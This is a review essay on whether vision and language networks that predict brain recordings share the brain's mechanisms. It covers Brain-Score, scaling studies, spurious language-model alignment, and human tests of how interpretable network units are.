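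Having a brain does not reliably give people insight into its mechanisms, or even into what causes their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people often cannot report these causes. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They strongly favoured the pairs further to the right, with shares of 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone who was asked about it denied that it had any effect. In other experiments the paper describes, people who had only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using common-sense theories about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing the cause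 directly.

Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that some of the experiments asked people to report things they could not have noticed, such as a difference between groups that received different treatments. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while solving a problem, and that they err mainly when asked for their reasons afterwards. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested that shoppers in the stockings experiment may have inspected the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one if it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, they were right to deny that position was their reason, because it affected their choice only by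 setting the order of inspection.

These criticisms make introspection look like a considerably better guide to thoughts and reasons. A shopper who thought aloud might well have revealed the rule of preferring the latest pair. But the shopper would still not have known which neurons compared the stockings, or how.

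## Vision networks compared with visual cortex

Large-scale comparisons between trained networks and brains began with vision. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), pass through areas such as V2 and V4, and arrive at the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, whose neurons help an animal recognise objects. If a network that predicted neural activity in these areas also worked the way they do, findings about the visual cortex would apply to the network and help people interpret it. How much a high prediction score helps with interpretation therefore depends on how strongly it indicates a shared mechanism.

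### Better recognisers, better predictors

Soon after AlexNet set off the modern boom in deep learning in 2012, Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in monkeys' IT cortex do. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, explain that this caused excitement because a network trained only to name objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT cortex, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better recognisers. This account became less clear when networks trained without labels also predicted neurons well.

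In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues launched Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they match data from monkeys and people. Anyone can submit a network, and some of the data stay private. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) describes several of its benchmarks. The IT cortex benchmark uses recordings from 168 electrode sites in monkeys that looked at 2,560 pictures. It measures linear predictivity from one layer of the network, holding out a tenth of the pictures in each of ten splits. The score is the average correlation, instead of $R^2$, expressed as a share of the highest possible score. The V1 and V2 benchmarks use 315 pictures of textures and about a hundred neurons in each area. A behavioural benchmark uses 240 pictures to test whether a network confuses the same objects with each other as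 primates do.

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also got higher neural scores. The correlation was a real discovery, because nobody had trained the networks on neural data. But it left open whether the best networks had converged on the brain's way of seeing or merely contained enough information for a regression to predict neural responses.

### Ties between very different networks

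One sign of a shared mechanism would be that only certain kinds of network match brain recordings well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) tested 47 vision networks on fMRI recordings from ten people, each of whom watched 1,102 three-second video clips. The networks had learned very different tasks. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict missing parts of videos, CLIP to match 400 million images with their captions, and VGGT to work out the three-dimensional structure of a scene from several views.

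V-JEPA 2 had the highest scores overall, but CLIP and VGGT came close. In most of the 19 visual regions, several networks fell within the margin of error of the best one. Such ties are unsurprising with linear regression, because its weights are free to fit the data, but they also appeared with RSA.

Höfling and colleagues compared these scores with two versions of the brain-brain ceiling. The lower ceiling measures how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. The higher one uses the average activity of nine people to predict a tenth person's, which cancels out much of the noise in individual recordings. The best networks reached or passed the lower ceiling in almost every region on linear predictivity, but generally fell short of it on RSA. One version of V-JEPA 2 reached 86 per cent of the lower ceiling in a region called V6, but only 57 per cent in V1 and 30 per cent in a region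 that responds to faces.

A model can reach the lower ceiling while still predicting brain activity poorly, because fMRI is noisy and one person's recordings predict another's poorly. VGGT's $R^2$ in V1, for example, was only 0.16. Höfling and colleagues point out that there are many more ways to resemble a brain weakly than strongly, so ties at low scores are weak evidence about mechanism.

To separate the tied networks, they looked at how each brain region relates to all the others. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, a neighbouring region somewhat less well, and a distant region worse still. A network layer that really resembled V1 should show the same pattern. Suppose the scores for three regions are as follows:

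| Predictor | V1 | V2 | Face region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A leaderboard for V1 would rank the two networks equal, even though the correlation with the brain's row is 1 for network A's row and −0.94 for network B's.

In the real data, these patterns were very similar from person to person but differed from region to region. For six regions, they also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections measured in a separate group of 1,065 people. No network's patterns matched the brain patterns as closely as different people's patterns matched each other. V-JEPA 2, which had the best ordinary scores, matched the patterns poorly in most regions. For most regions, Höfling and colleagues found very few networks that came close to the best on both the score and the pattern match.

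The brains may have had a small advantage in this comparison, because scanners can blur together activity in neighbouring regions. This would affect every brain used as a predictor but no network. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about interpreting a network by matching its layers to brain areas. On linear predictivity, the V-JEPA 2 layers that matched V1 predicted higher areas about as well. V1 neurons respond mostly to simple features such as edges, so a researcher who treated such a layer as an artificial V1 would probably overlook much of what it represents.

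### Units and images that the usual tests miss

Most benchmarks use a network to predict brain responses. In a 2026 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Muzellec and Kar also tested the reverse. The networks explained about half of the variance in the responses of monkeys' neurons, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions, so the method does not always produce an imbalance.

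The earlier example of danger and a red light shows how a good score can hide such units. Suppose the brain has one unit for each feature, and the network has the same two units plus a third that responds to watermarks on photographs. The network predicts both of the brain's units perfectly, but no weighted sum of the brain's units predicts the watermark unit. Understanding this brain completely would not help a neuroscientist understand the third unit, although the network's output might depend heavily on it. Some of the units that Muzellec and Kar could not predict may be unimportant, since a network's output need not depend on all of its activity, but comparing the network with the brain cannot show which ones matter.

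Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences in what networks and people ignore. In colour science, metamers are lights that look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. To make a metamer for a network, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity that a photograph evoked in one layer, then adjusted random noise until it evoked nearly the same activity. From that layer onwards, the network responds to the two images in nearly the same way.

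People often could not recognise anything in metamers generated to match a network's late-layer response to a natural image. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers, which suggests that much of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network rather than required by the task. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than the networks did. The networks whose metamers were easiest for people to recognise did not reliably score highest on brain benchmarks.

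The fact that no animal ever sees metamers is a fair defence of the networks as predictors of responses to photographs, but it is less help to someone trying to interpret the networks. A researcher who saw a late unit respond to every photograph of a dog in a collection, and to nothing else in it, would naturally label the unit a dog detector. Yet the unit may respond just as strongly to a metamer that looks like static, and benchmarks made up of photographs would never reveal this.

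### The dispute over scale

Vision networks have become much larger and more accurate since the early comparisons. Linsley and colleagues argue that this has made them worse models of the brain. Among the networks on the Brain-Score benchmark, the match with IT cortex improved with accuracy until networks correctly labelled about 70 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that level, the match worsened as accuracy rose.

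Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. They tested hundreds of publicly available networks, 111 of which recognised objects about as accurately as people and four of which did better. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT cortex no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better neural scores. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices that Linsley and colleagues examined, including size, type of architecture and variety of training data, explained the differences in neural scores.

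In their third comparison, Linsley and colleagues examined which parts of an image networks use to recognise objects. People playing an online game called ClickMe highlighted the parts of a photograph that they thought mattered for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with estimates of which pixels most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network, which had been trained to resist images altered to fool it, captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. The human maps record what people believe they use, which may differ from what they actually use, but people would have to be badly mistaken for watermarks to be important to how they recognise a fish.

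Public networks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a trend among them. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training images separately. Neural scores rose with the amount of computation used in training and then levelled off. Behavioural scores kept rising. The curves that fitted best were

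$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. According to these formulas, increasing the computation from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations would raise the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46, but the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

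Convolutional networks scored fairly high on similarity to the visual cortex before any training, while transformers needed a great deal of data to catch up. Part of a network's score can therefore come from its design rather than its training.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), from the same laboratory, extended the work to eight sets of recordings, including electrical and magnetic signals measured outside people's heads. It reports that neural scores levelled off in all eight. Twelve large public networks, some trained on more than two billion images, followed the curves fitted to the smaller networks.

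One of their analyses seems to contradict Linsley and colleagues, but both findings could be true. Among networks that were at least 40 per cent accurate, more accurate networks still had higher neural scores, with correlations of 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on Ecoset, another image collection. Linsley and colleagues place the turning point at 70 per cent, so scores could rise steeply between 40 and 70 per cent and fall slightly after that, and the overall correlation would still be positive.

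| Study | Networks | Recordings | Compared with | Neural scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of existing networks, trained in many ways | Monkey IT cortex | Accuracy | Rise, then fall |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 networks trained under controlled conditions | Monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT | Computation, data and size | Rise, then level off |
| Gokce and colleagues | The same controlled networks and 12 large public ones | Eight datasets from monkeys and people | Computation, data, size and accuracy | Rise, then level off |

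The studies also summarise their results differently. On Brain-Score, Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so a few exceptional networks near the peak can make similarity appear to fall at higher accuracy. Gokce and colleagues fitted curves that can flatten but cannot turn downwards, and they averaged over many brain areas, which could hide a fall in IT cortex. The evidence for a plateau is stronger because it comes from controlled training and several kinds of recording. A real decline is possible, but the evidence for it is narrower. Neither group found that current kinds of network become steadily more like the visual cortex as they get larger.

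Scores also depend heavily on how much brain data the experimenter has. Gokce and colleagues found that using more recorded responses to fit the regression raised the score more than any change to the network did. For four of the eight datasets, they predicted from their curves that enough recordings would produce a perfect score. A network can therefore appear more brain-like without changing, so it is unsafe to compare scores from different studies.

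The plateau is a problem for Yamins and Nayebi's argument that hard tasks force brains and networks towards the same solution. If they did, more capable networks should keep getting closer to the brain. One possible reply is that labelling photographs is not the task that shaped the visual system, so getting better at it eventually stops making networks more brain-like. V-JEPA 2's lead on the video recordings partly supports this reply, because predicting what happens in a video seems closer to what animals need. But V-JEPA 2 did badly on the relations between regions, where a shared solution should have produced a good match.

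Gokce and Schrimpf found that more heavily trained networks made increasingly human-like mistakes, while Linsley and colleagues found that more accurate networks relied on parts of the image that differed increasingly from those people use. These findings are compatible because a network can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason. For example, a person may confuse a wolf with a husky because their faces are similar, while a network may confuse them because both often appear in snow.

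### Stricter standards for likeness

Supporters of brain comparisons mostly accept that current benchmarks are too easy and propose better ones. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* asks whether someone given only the measurements could tell a network from another brain. The procedure collects two sets of distances, using whatever measure $\mathcal{M}$ the researcher has chosen:

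$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are recordings from two animals or people, and $X_m$ is the network's activity for the same inputs. The network passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger. For a model of a whole animal, behaviour must pass as well.

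By this standard, networks are closer to some brain areas than the usual scores suggest. The paper reports that networks predict monkey IT cortex about 90 per cent as well as one animal predicts another, and do almost as well in mouse visual cortex. They remain far behind in part of the monkey's frontal cortex and in human hearing.

The test can be too lenient, especially with few animals. Two monkeys give at most two monkey-to-monkey distances and two distances from the network. Even if both of the network's distances are larger, that ranking would occur by chance one time in six, so no test based on ranks could reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. The result then depends entirely on the requirement that the network's distances not be systematically larger, and there is almost no data to judge that. The paper answers that a network which passes too easily has exposed a weakness in the dataset,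 and that experimenters should respond with more neurons, more varied stimuli and other measures. It compares this to the repeated questioning in Turing's original test. Höfling and colleagues' patterns are an example of a further round of questions.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* addresses how to measure the similarity between a network and a brain. Two animals of the same species do not have matching neurons, so comparing them requires some translation between their responses. The paper proposes finding the strictest set of translations that still maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible, then using the same set to compare networks with brains. A set that is too strict would make two mice look unrelated, while one that is too flexible would make V1 look like any other area.

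To check a candidate set, the researchers compute a silhouette score for each set of responses:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the same area in other animals and $b$ is the average distance to different areas. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the score is 0.75. An overly strict method might give 0.7 and 0.9, for a score of 0.22, and an overly flexible one 0.1 and 0.2, for a score of 0.5.

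They first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of a network that models mouse visual cortex. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Each unit adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear step, here a smooth function similar to ReLU. Before the nonlinear step, the copies' responses were close to weighted sums of one another. After it, linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well in the middle layers, but the match recovered before the next layer's nonlinear step. The paper compares this to a zip that repeatedly opens and closes.

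A translation that undoes the nonlinear step, applies a weighted sum and then reapplies the step predicted responses much better. It did almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million responses to find the best possible mapping. It also told layers apart better than linear regression, RSA or a method that pairs up individual units. Accounting for a detail of the mechanism improved both prediction and the ability to tell mechanisms apart, so more accurate prediction does not always make mechanisms harder to tell apart.

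The pairing method matched individual units poorly across copies, even though the copies had the same design and learned the same task. This is some evidence against expecting the near one-to-one matches that follow from Yamins and Nayebi's theorem under ideal conditions. An explanation of what one unit does in one copy may not apply to any single unit in another, let alone in a brain. It might still apply to a combination of units, which the translation would identify.

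### Likeness and readability after a pass

A network that passed all of these tests would be about as brain-like as another brain, but people still might not be able to understand it. The history of vision models suggests that models can even become harder to understand as their scores improve. Older models of V1 used Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and angle in one part of an image and are easy to understand from a drawing. According to the paper that proposes the NeuroAI Turing Test, models built from hand-chosen features like these consistently predicted the responses of large populations of neurons less well than deep networks do. Modelling V1 more accurately therefore meant replacing models that people could understand with networks that are harder to interpret.

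This doesn't show that likeness to the brain makes networks harder to interpret, because deep networks are also larger and far more capable than a set of filters. The inter-animal work favours networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet, with similar units close together, a kind of layout that Mineault and colleagues thought might help interpretation. Comparing these networks with equally accurate ones that lack the layout might be fairer. If people could explain the networks with the layout more easily, that would be direct evidence that one brain-like trait makes networks easier to interpret.

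The NeuroAI Turing Test makes a more modest case for legibility, which is that explanations are easier to find in a network that predicts the brain than in the brain itself. Work on the salamander's retina supports this claim. As Linsley and colleagues describe, researchers trained networks to predict the retina's output neurons, then examined the networks' units to explain puzzling effects, such as how the retina anticipates the position of a moving object. The networks' resemblance to the retina made these explanations useful for understanding the retina, but researchers found them through access to every unit, which did not depend on the resemblance.

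## Language models compared with human brain recordings

Neuroscientists know much less about how the brain understands sentences than about how it detects edges. No laboratory animal can substitute for a human reader, so comparisons with language models depend on recordings from people. Most use fMRI, and some use electrodes on the surface of patients' brains.

### From a text to a brain score

Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person reads or hears a text, and they give a language model the same text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 48 layers, each producing 1,600 numbers per token. The numbers depend on earlier words as well as the current one, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

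An fMRI scanner is slow, so a person may read several words during one measurement. Researchers add or average the model's activations for the tokens in that measurement, or keep only the last token's. They then calculate linear predictivity as in vision studies, holding out part of the text for testing.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In the first set, ten people in an fMRI scanner read 627 sentences in short passages. In the second, five people with electrodes read 52 separate sentences, one word at a time. In the third, five people in a scanner listened to eight stories. The researchers used only recordings from parts of the brain that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They divided each model's correlation with the recordings by an estimated ceiling,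 the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow.

GPT2-XL came close to 100 per cent of the ceiling for the passages and the single sentences, and reached 32 per cent for the stories. Earlier models had typically reached at most 30 to 50 per cent. But the ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the single sentences. Squaring these correlations suggests that a model at the ceiling predicts roughly 10 per cent of the recorded variation for the passages and 3 per cent for the single sentences.

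### Brains and models as predictors of the next word

Models that were better at predicting the next word of a text also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the three datasets. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised to predict upcoming words, and that this helps it extract meaning. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) also treats next-word prediction as common to brains and models.

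Untrained models with random connections also did surprisingly well. GPT2-XL averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling without training, which suggested that the transformer design itself was somewhat brain-like.

If the prediction hypothesis is right, it is an important discovery about brains. It adds less to anyone's understanding of the models, because engineers had chosen next-word prediction as the training task. The engineers didn't know how the models predict the next word.

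### Predicting brain activity without the words

Schrimpf and colleagues tested each model on data left out of the fitting, but they chose that data at random, so one sentence of a passage could be in the test set while its neighbours were in the training set. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly, so sentences close in time evoke similar responses whatever they mean.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, measured how much this helps a model. They built a comparison model that contains no information about words. It gives similar numbers to neighbouring sentences in a passage, and numbers that don't overlap to sentences in different passages. For two passages of two sentences each, it might look like this:

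| Sentence | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Passage A, first | (1, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Passage A, second | (0.6, 1, 0, 0) |
| Passage B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0.6) |
| Passage B, second | (0, 0, 0.6, 1) |

Suppose activity at one site in the brain is 5 units above average for the first sentence of passage A and 5 below average for the first sentence of passage B. A regression that fits these two sentences with the smallest possible weights predicts 4.4 above average for the second sentence of A and 4.4 below for the second sentence of B. If activity drifts slowly, both predictions will be accurate. But if the researchers hold out all of passage B, no training sentence uses the last two numbers, and the regression can only predict the average.

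With random splits, the wordless model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. To find out whether the two models were predicting the same part of the brain's activity, the researchers combined them and calculated

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + GPT2-XL}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}$$

If GPT2-XL alone has an $R^2$ of 0.10, the wordless model has 0.08 and both together have 0.11, then GPT2-XL adds 0.03. This is 30 per cent of its own $R^2$, so the wordless model accounts for the other 70 per cent. In the real data, the wordless model accounted for over 80 per cent of what GPT2-XL predicted for the passages, over 50 per cent for the single sentences and nearly all for the stories. Some of this overlap could still reflect language, because neighbouring sentences tend to be about the same thing.

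Holding out whole passages, sentences or stories removed the wordless model's advantage and changed several of the 2021 conclusions. For the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers had predicted the brain recordings best with random splits, but its middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Models that process text only from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, no longer consistently outperformed models that use the words on both sides.

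The correlation with next-word prediction also disappeared unless the analysis included two models that represent each word with the same numbers in every sentence. Both models predicted words and brain recordings poorly, and two such outliers can produce a correlation even if the other 34 models show no trend. Studies that link brain scores to other abilities, such as those gained from instruction tuning, need the same check if they used random splits.

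### Sentence length, position and single words

Even with better splits, much simpler features could account for most of what GPT2-XL predicted. Hadidi and colleagues used the position of a word or sentence and, for the two fMRI datasets, the number of words per measurement. For the passages, they added GloVe, an older model that gives each word a fixed set of numbers reflecting its meaning.

| | Passages | Single sentences | Stories |
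|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL's share of the ceiling in 2021 | about 100% | about 100% | 32% |
| Share of its predictions that the wordless model accounts for (random splits) | over 80% | over 50% | nearly 100% |
| Share that the simple features account for (whole passages, sentences or stories held out) | over 85% | over 80% | nearly 100% |

Feghhi and colleagues broke the passage result down further by adding features in order from the simplest to the most complex. The passages came from two experiments, with 384 and 243 sentences.

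| Features included | Share of GPT2-XL's predictions, 384 sentences | Share, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus the fixed meanings of words | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Sentence length, position and word meaning overlap in what they predict, and this procedure credits the overlap to whichever feature is added first. So the table shows how much simple features can account for, but GPT2-XL's word meanings may contribute more than the second row adds.

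Sentence length and position accounted for at least 98 per cent of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted in the brain recordings for the passages. The researchers explained that in a random network of this design, the first nonlinear step gives each token's activity a slightly positive average. If that average is 0.3, the tokens of a ten-word sentence add up to about 3 and those of a twenty-word sentence to about 6, so the total rises with sentence length. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed set of numbers for each position in the text, so even without training it produces similar activity for sentences at the same position. These findings greatly weaken the case that the transformer design is brain-like.

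Word position can, however, track comprehension itself. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. Both a feature that counts words and a model that represents the growing meaning will predict that rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

### How far the criticism reaches

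*Open reviews* (2025), a page of signed reviews by the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, includes a long response to an earlier version of the critique. Nastase agreed that random splits had undermined core results, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He pointed out that many laboratories had always held out continuous stretches of text or entire stories. The published critique supports this point, since only one of the 28 studies it reviewed that used other datasets had random splits.

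The three datasets are also small and unusual. Nastase pointed to work by Caucheteux and King that found the correlation with next-word prediction in fMRI recordings from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. Another study found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues accept that larger studies with natural stories often report the correlation, and they limit their conclusion to the datasets they analysed. With so little data per person, regression may also not have made full use of a model with 1,600 numbers per token. This would favour the simple features.

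Other work supports a real effect. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the correlation between language models and fMRI recordings persists after dimensionality reduction and with different similarity measures. The correlation is specific to models trained on human language, so having many units cannot fully explain it. In Rahbar's fine-tuning experiment, mismatched brain responses recovered most of the score, but the correct responses added between 0.03 and 0.07.

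The effect can be real even if the prediction hypothesis is wrong. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) suggests that language models fit brain data because training leads them to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. Learning to guess the next word of "the dogs in the park..." tends to make a model represent that "dogs" is plural. A brain could represent the same fact to understand who is doing what, without guessing any words.

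*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested the prediction hypothesis on people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Transformers predicted activity across a wide network of brain areas in all three languages. If prediction were the main reason, one would expect the layers' brain scores to follow a pattern related to surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is:

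$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Neither surprisal nor a measure of how far each layer compresses its information reproduced the pattern of scores across layers. The paper concludes that the match between models and brains is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared computations.

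### A test with four levels

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes that a claim of alignment should pass four tests:

1. The model must predict held-out brain activity better than simple features and better than every one of a set of severe controls. These include random numbers that change as slowly as brain activity, the model's own activity shifted in time, and its activity for text with the words in the wrong order.
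2. Its pattern of similarity to many brain sites must resemble the pattern for a real brain site, as in the cross-region tests in vision.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model's activity, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of matching brain responses more than others.
4. The evidence must come reasonably close to a brain-brain ceiling.

Success on one of the four tests cannot make up for failure on another. Jia applied the tests to six language models, using electrode recordings from two datasets and magnetic recordings from a third. None of the 146 combinations of model, brain region and other conditions passed any of the tests.

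Jia also tried signals that should pass, to check that passing the tests was possible. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four tests. Simple checks detected the brain's responses to the start of words and, where audio was available, to changes in loudness. When brain activity replaced the model, repeated recordings in one dataset passed the second and fourth tests on all nine summary measures.

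In another dataset, comparisons between different people passed on none of the nine. One human brain would therefore fail as a model of another in that dataset, so a language model's failure there would be little evidence that it was unlike a brain. The brain recordings also did not have to pass the first or third test, so only the artificial signal shows that passing all four is possible.

There are other reasons to be careful with the negative result. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive raw correlation between the model's predictions and the brain. These data mostly failed to show the basic effect that other studies report, so they are weak evidence about whether severe controls would explain it away. Taking the best of many noisy controls also makes the test harder to pass, because one of them will often score well by luck. The third test was not independent,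 since a combination could pass it only after passing the prediction test.

Jia used data that others had processed, and the largest of the six models has only 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the 2,304 comparisons in the second test came from a dataset with only one recording run usable for that test, so there were few independent measurements despite the large number of comparisons. Given these limits, Jia concludes only that prediction scores are not enough to establish alignment, not that models and brains are unrelated. The examples of perfect scores with mixed units or opposite preferences support the same conclusion and do not have these limitations.

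### Photographs for people, captions for models

*Alignment between Brains and AI* provides the strongest evidence that more capable language models are more brain-like. The study made 60 million comparisons between models and brains. Across 36 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, it found a correlation of 0.89 between performance and brain similarity. The four people in the study looked at photographs, while the language models received a written caption for each one. The study measured similarity with a form of CKA, which does not use regression.

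This design avoids some of the problems with the reading studies because the people saw no sentences, so their brains could not have been responding to a word's position or the speed of the text. If a model's arrangement of captions resembles a person's arrangement of photographs, the most likely reason is that both reflect what is in the scene. That supports Huh and colleagues' idea that systems converge on similar categories, but it doesn't test whether models process language as people do. The models were most similar to the brain in areas that combine many kinds of information, not specifically in language areas.

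As with public vision networks, these models differ in many ways at once, so the correlation can't show why the better ones score higher. The study looked for evidence about causes by tracking Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Similarity to the brain levelled off after about a tenth of training, when performance on two language tests was only about half its final level. The paper suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards ability.

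A rise in brain similarity before a rise in ability is weak evidence that the ability depends on the similarity. Babies usually get teeth before they talk, but they don't need teeth to learn words. Later in training, the Pythia models became much more capable with no overall increase in brain similarity, and similarity in their middle layers fell moderately.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* also suggests that training models to be more brain-like could make them easier to interpret. But the study measured similarity and performance, not how well people could interpret its models.

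### A good prediction without an explanation

If a layer of a vision network matches V1, researchers have at least a starting point for interpreting it, because they know that many V1 neurons respond to edges. They know much less about the brain's language network. Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that the precise computations behind language processing in the brain "remain unknown", so even a perfect match between a model and this network would have linked two systems that nobody could explain. They also noted that it was unclear which parts of a model correspond to which parts of the brain's language system.

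The researchers planned to investigate the best-scoring models in more detail, "ideally leading to intuitive theories of their inner workings". They expected this to be easier than studying brains because all of a model's parts are accessible, but that is true of any artificial network. The score can help someone who wants to learn about the brain choose which model to study, but they still have to explain that model starting from its own units and connections.

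For the same reason, Höfling and colleagues want researchers to distinguish models that are useful for predicting brain activity from models that compute as the brain does. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) proposes treating AI models much as biologists treat fruit flies, as systems to alter and observe. Flies are useful this way even though their resemblance to people does not explain how either works.

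*Back to the Feature* (2026) argues that a single score shows that a model matches the brain but not how. It uses electrode recordings from people listening to a story to look for the particular dimensions of the model's activity that produce the match. This could tell researchers where to look inside a model, but they would still have to work out what those dimensions represent and how the model computes them.

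Untrained GPT2-XL is the clearest case in which researchers explained a brain score almost completely. They worked out how a random network comes to carry information about sentence length and position, then checked that this information was enough to predict the recordings. The network's resemblance to the brain had at first misled people about the network, and researchers explained the resemblance by studying how the network worked.

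## What people can read inside networks

Researchers can compute a network's brain score without understanding the network. To find out whether people can understand it, they have to test people. Most of these tests have used vision networks because volunteers need no training to look at pictures.

### Guessing what activates a unit

In the standard task, a volunteer sees two sets of nine images. The first set strongly activates one unit in a network, and the second barely activates it. The volunteer then picks which of two new images should activate the unit more. If the first set is full of wheels and the second has none, a bicycle is a better choice than a lake. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a score well above 50 per cent suggests that people have learned something about the unit.

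In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave this task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. They had some reason to expect newer networks to be more readable, because networks trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's and so might also rely on features that people use. The oldest network, GoogLeNet, was then almost ten years old and had 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. Some networks had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

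When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80 per cent on all nine networks. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were too small to be statistically reliable. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret. This is evidence against inferring interpretability from human-likeness, at least when the likeness is in behaviour rather than internal activity.

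Even 80 per cent gives too favourable an impression, because the two new images in each trial were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, the stronger one at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, people did much worse. Scores fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images made to activate the unit. People had learned what activates a unit most, but much less about how it responds to other images.

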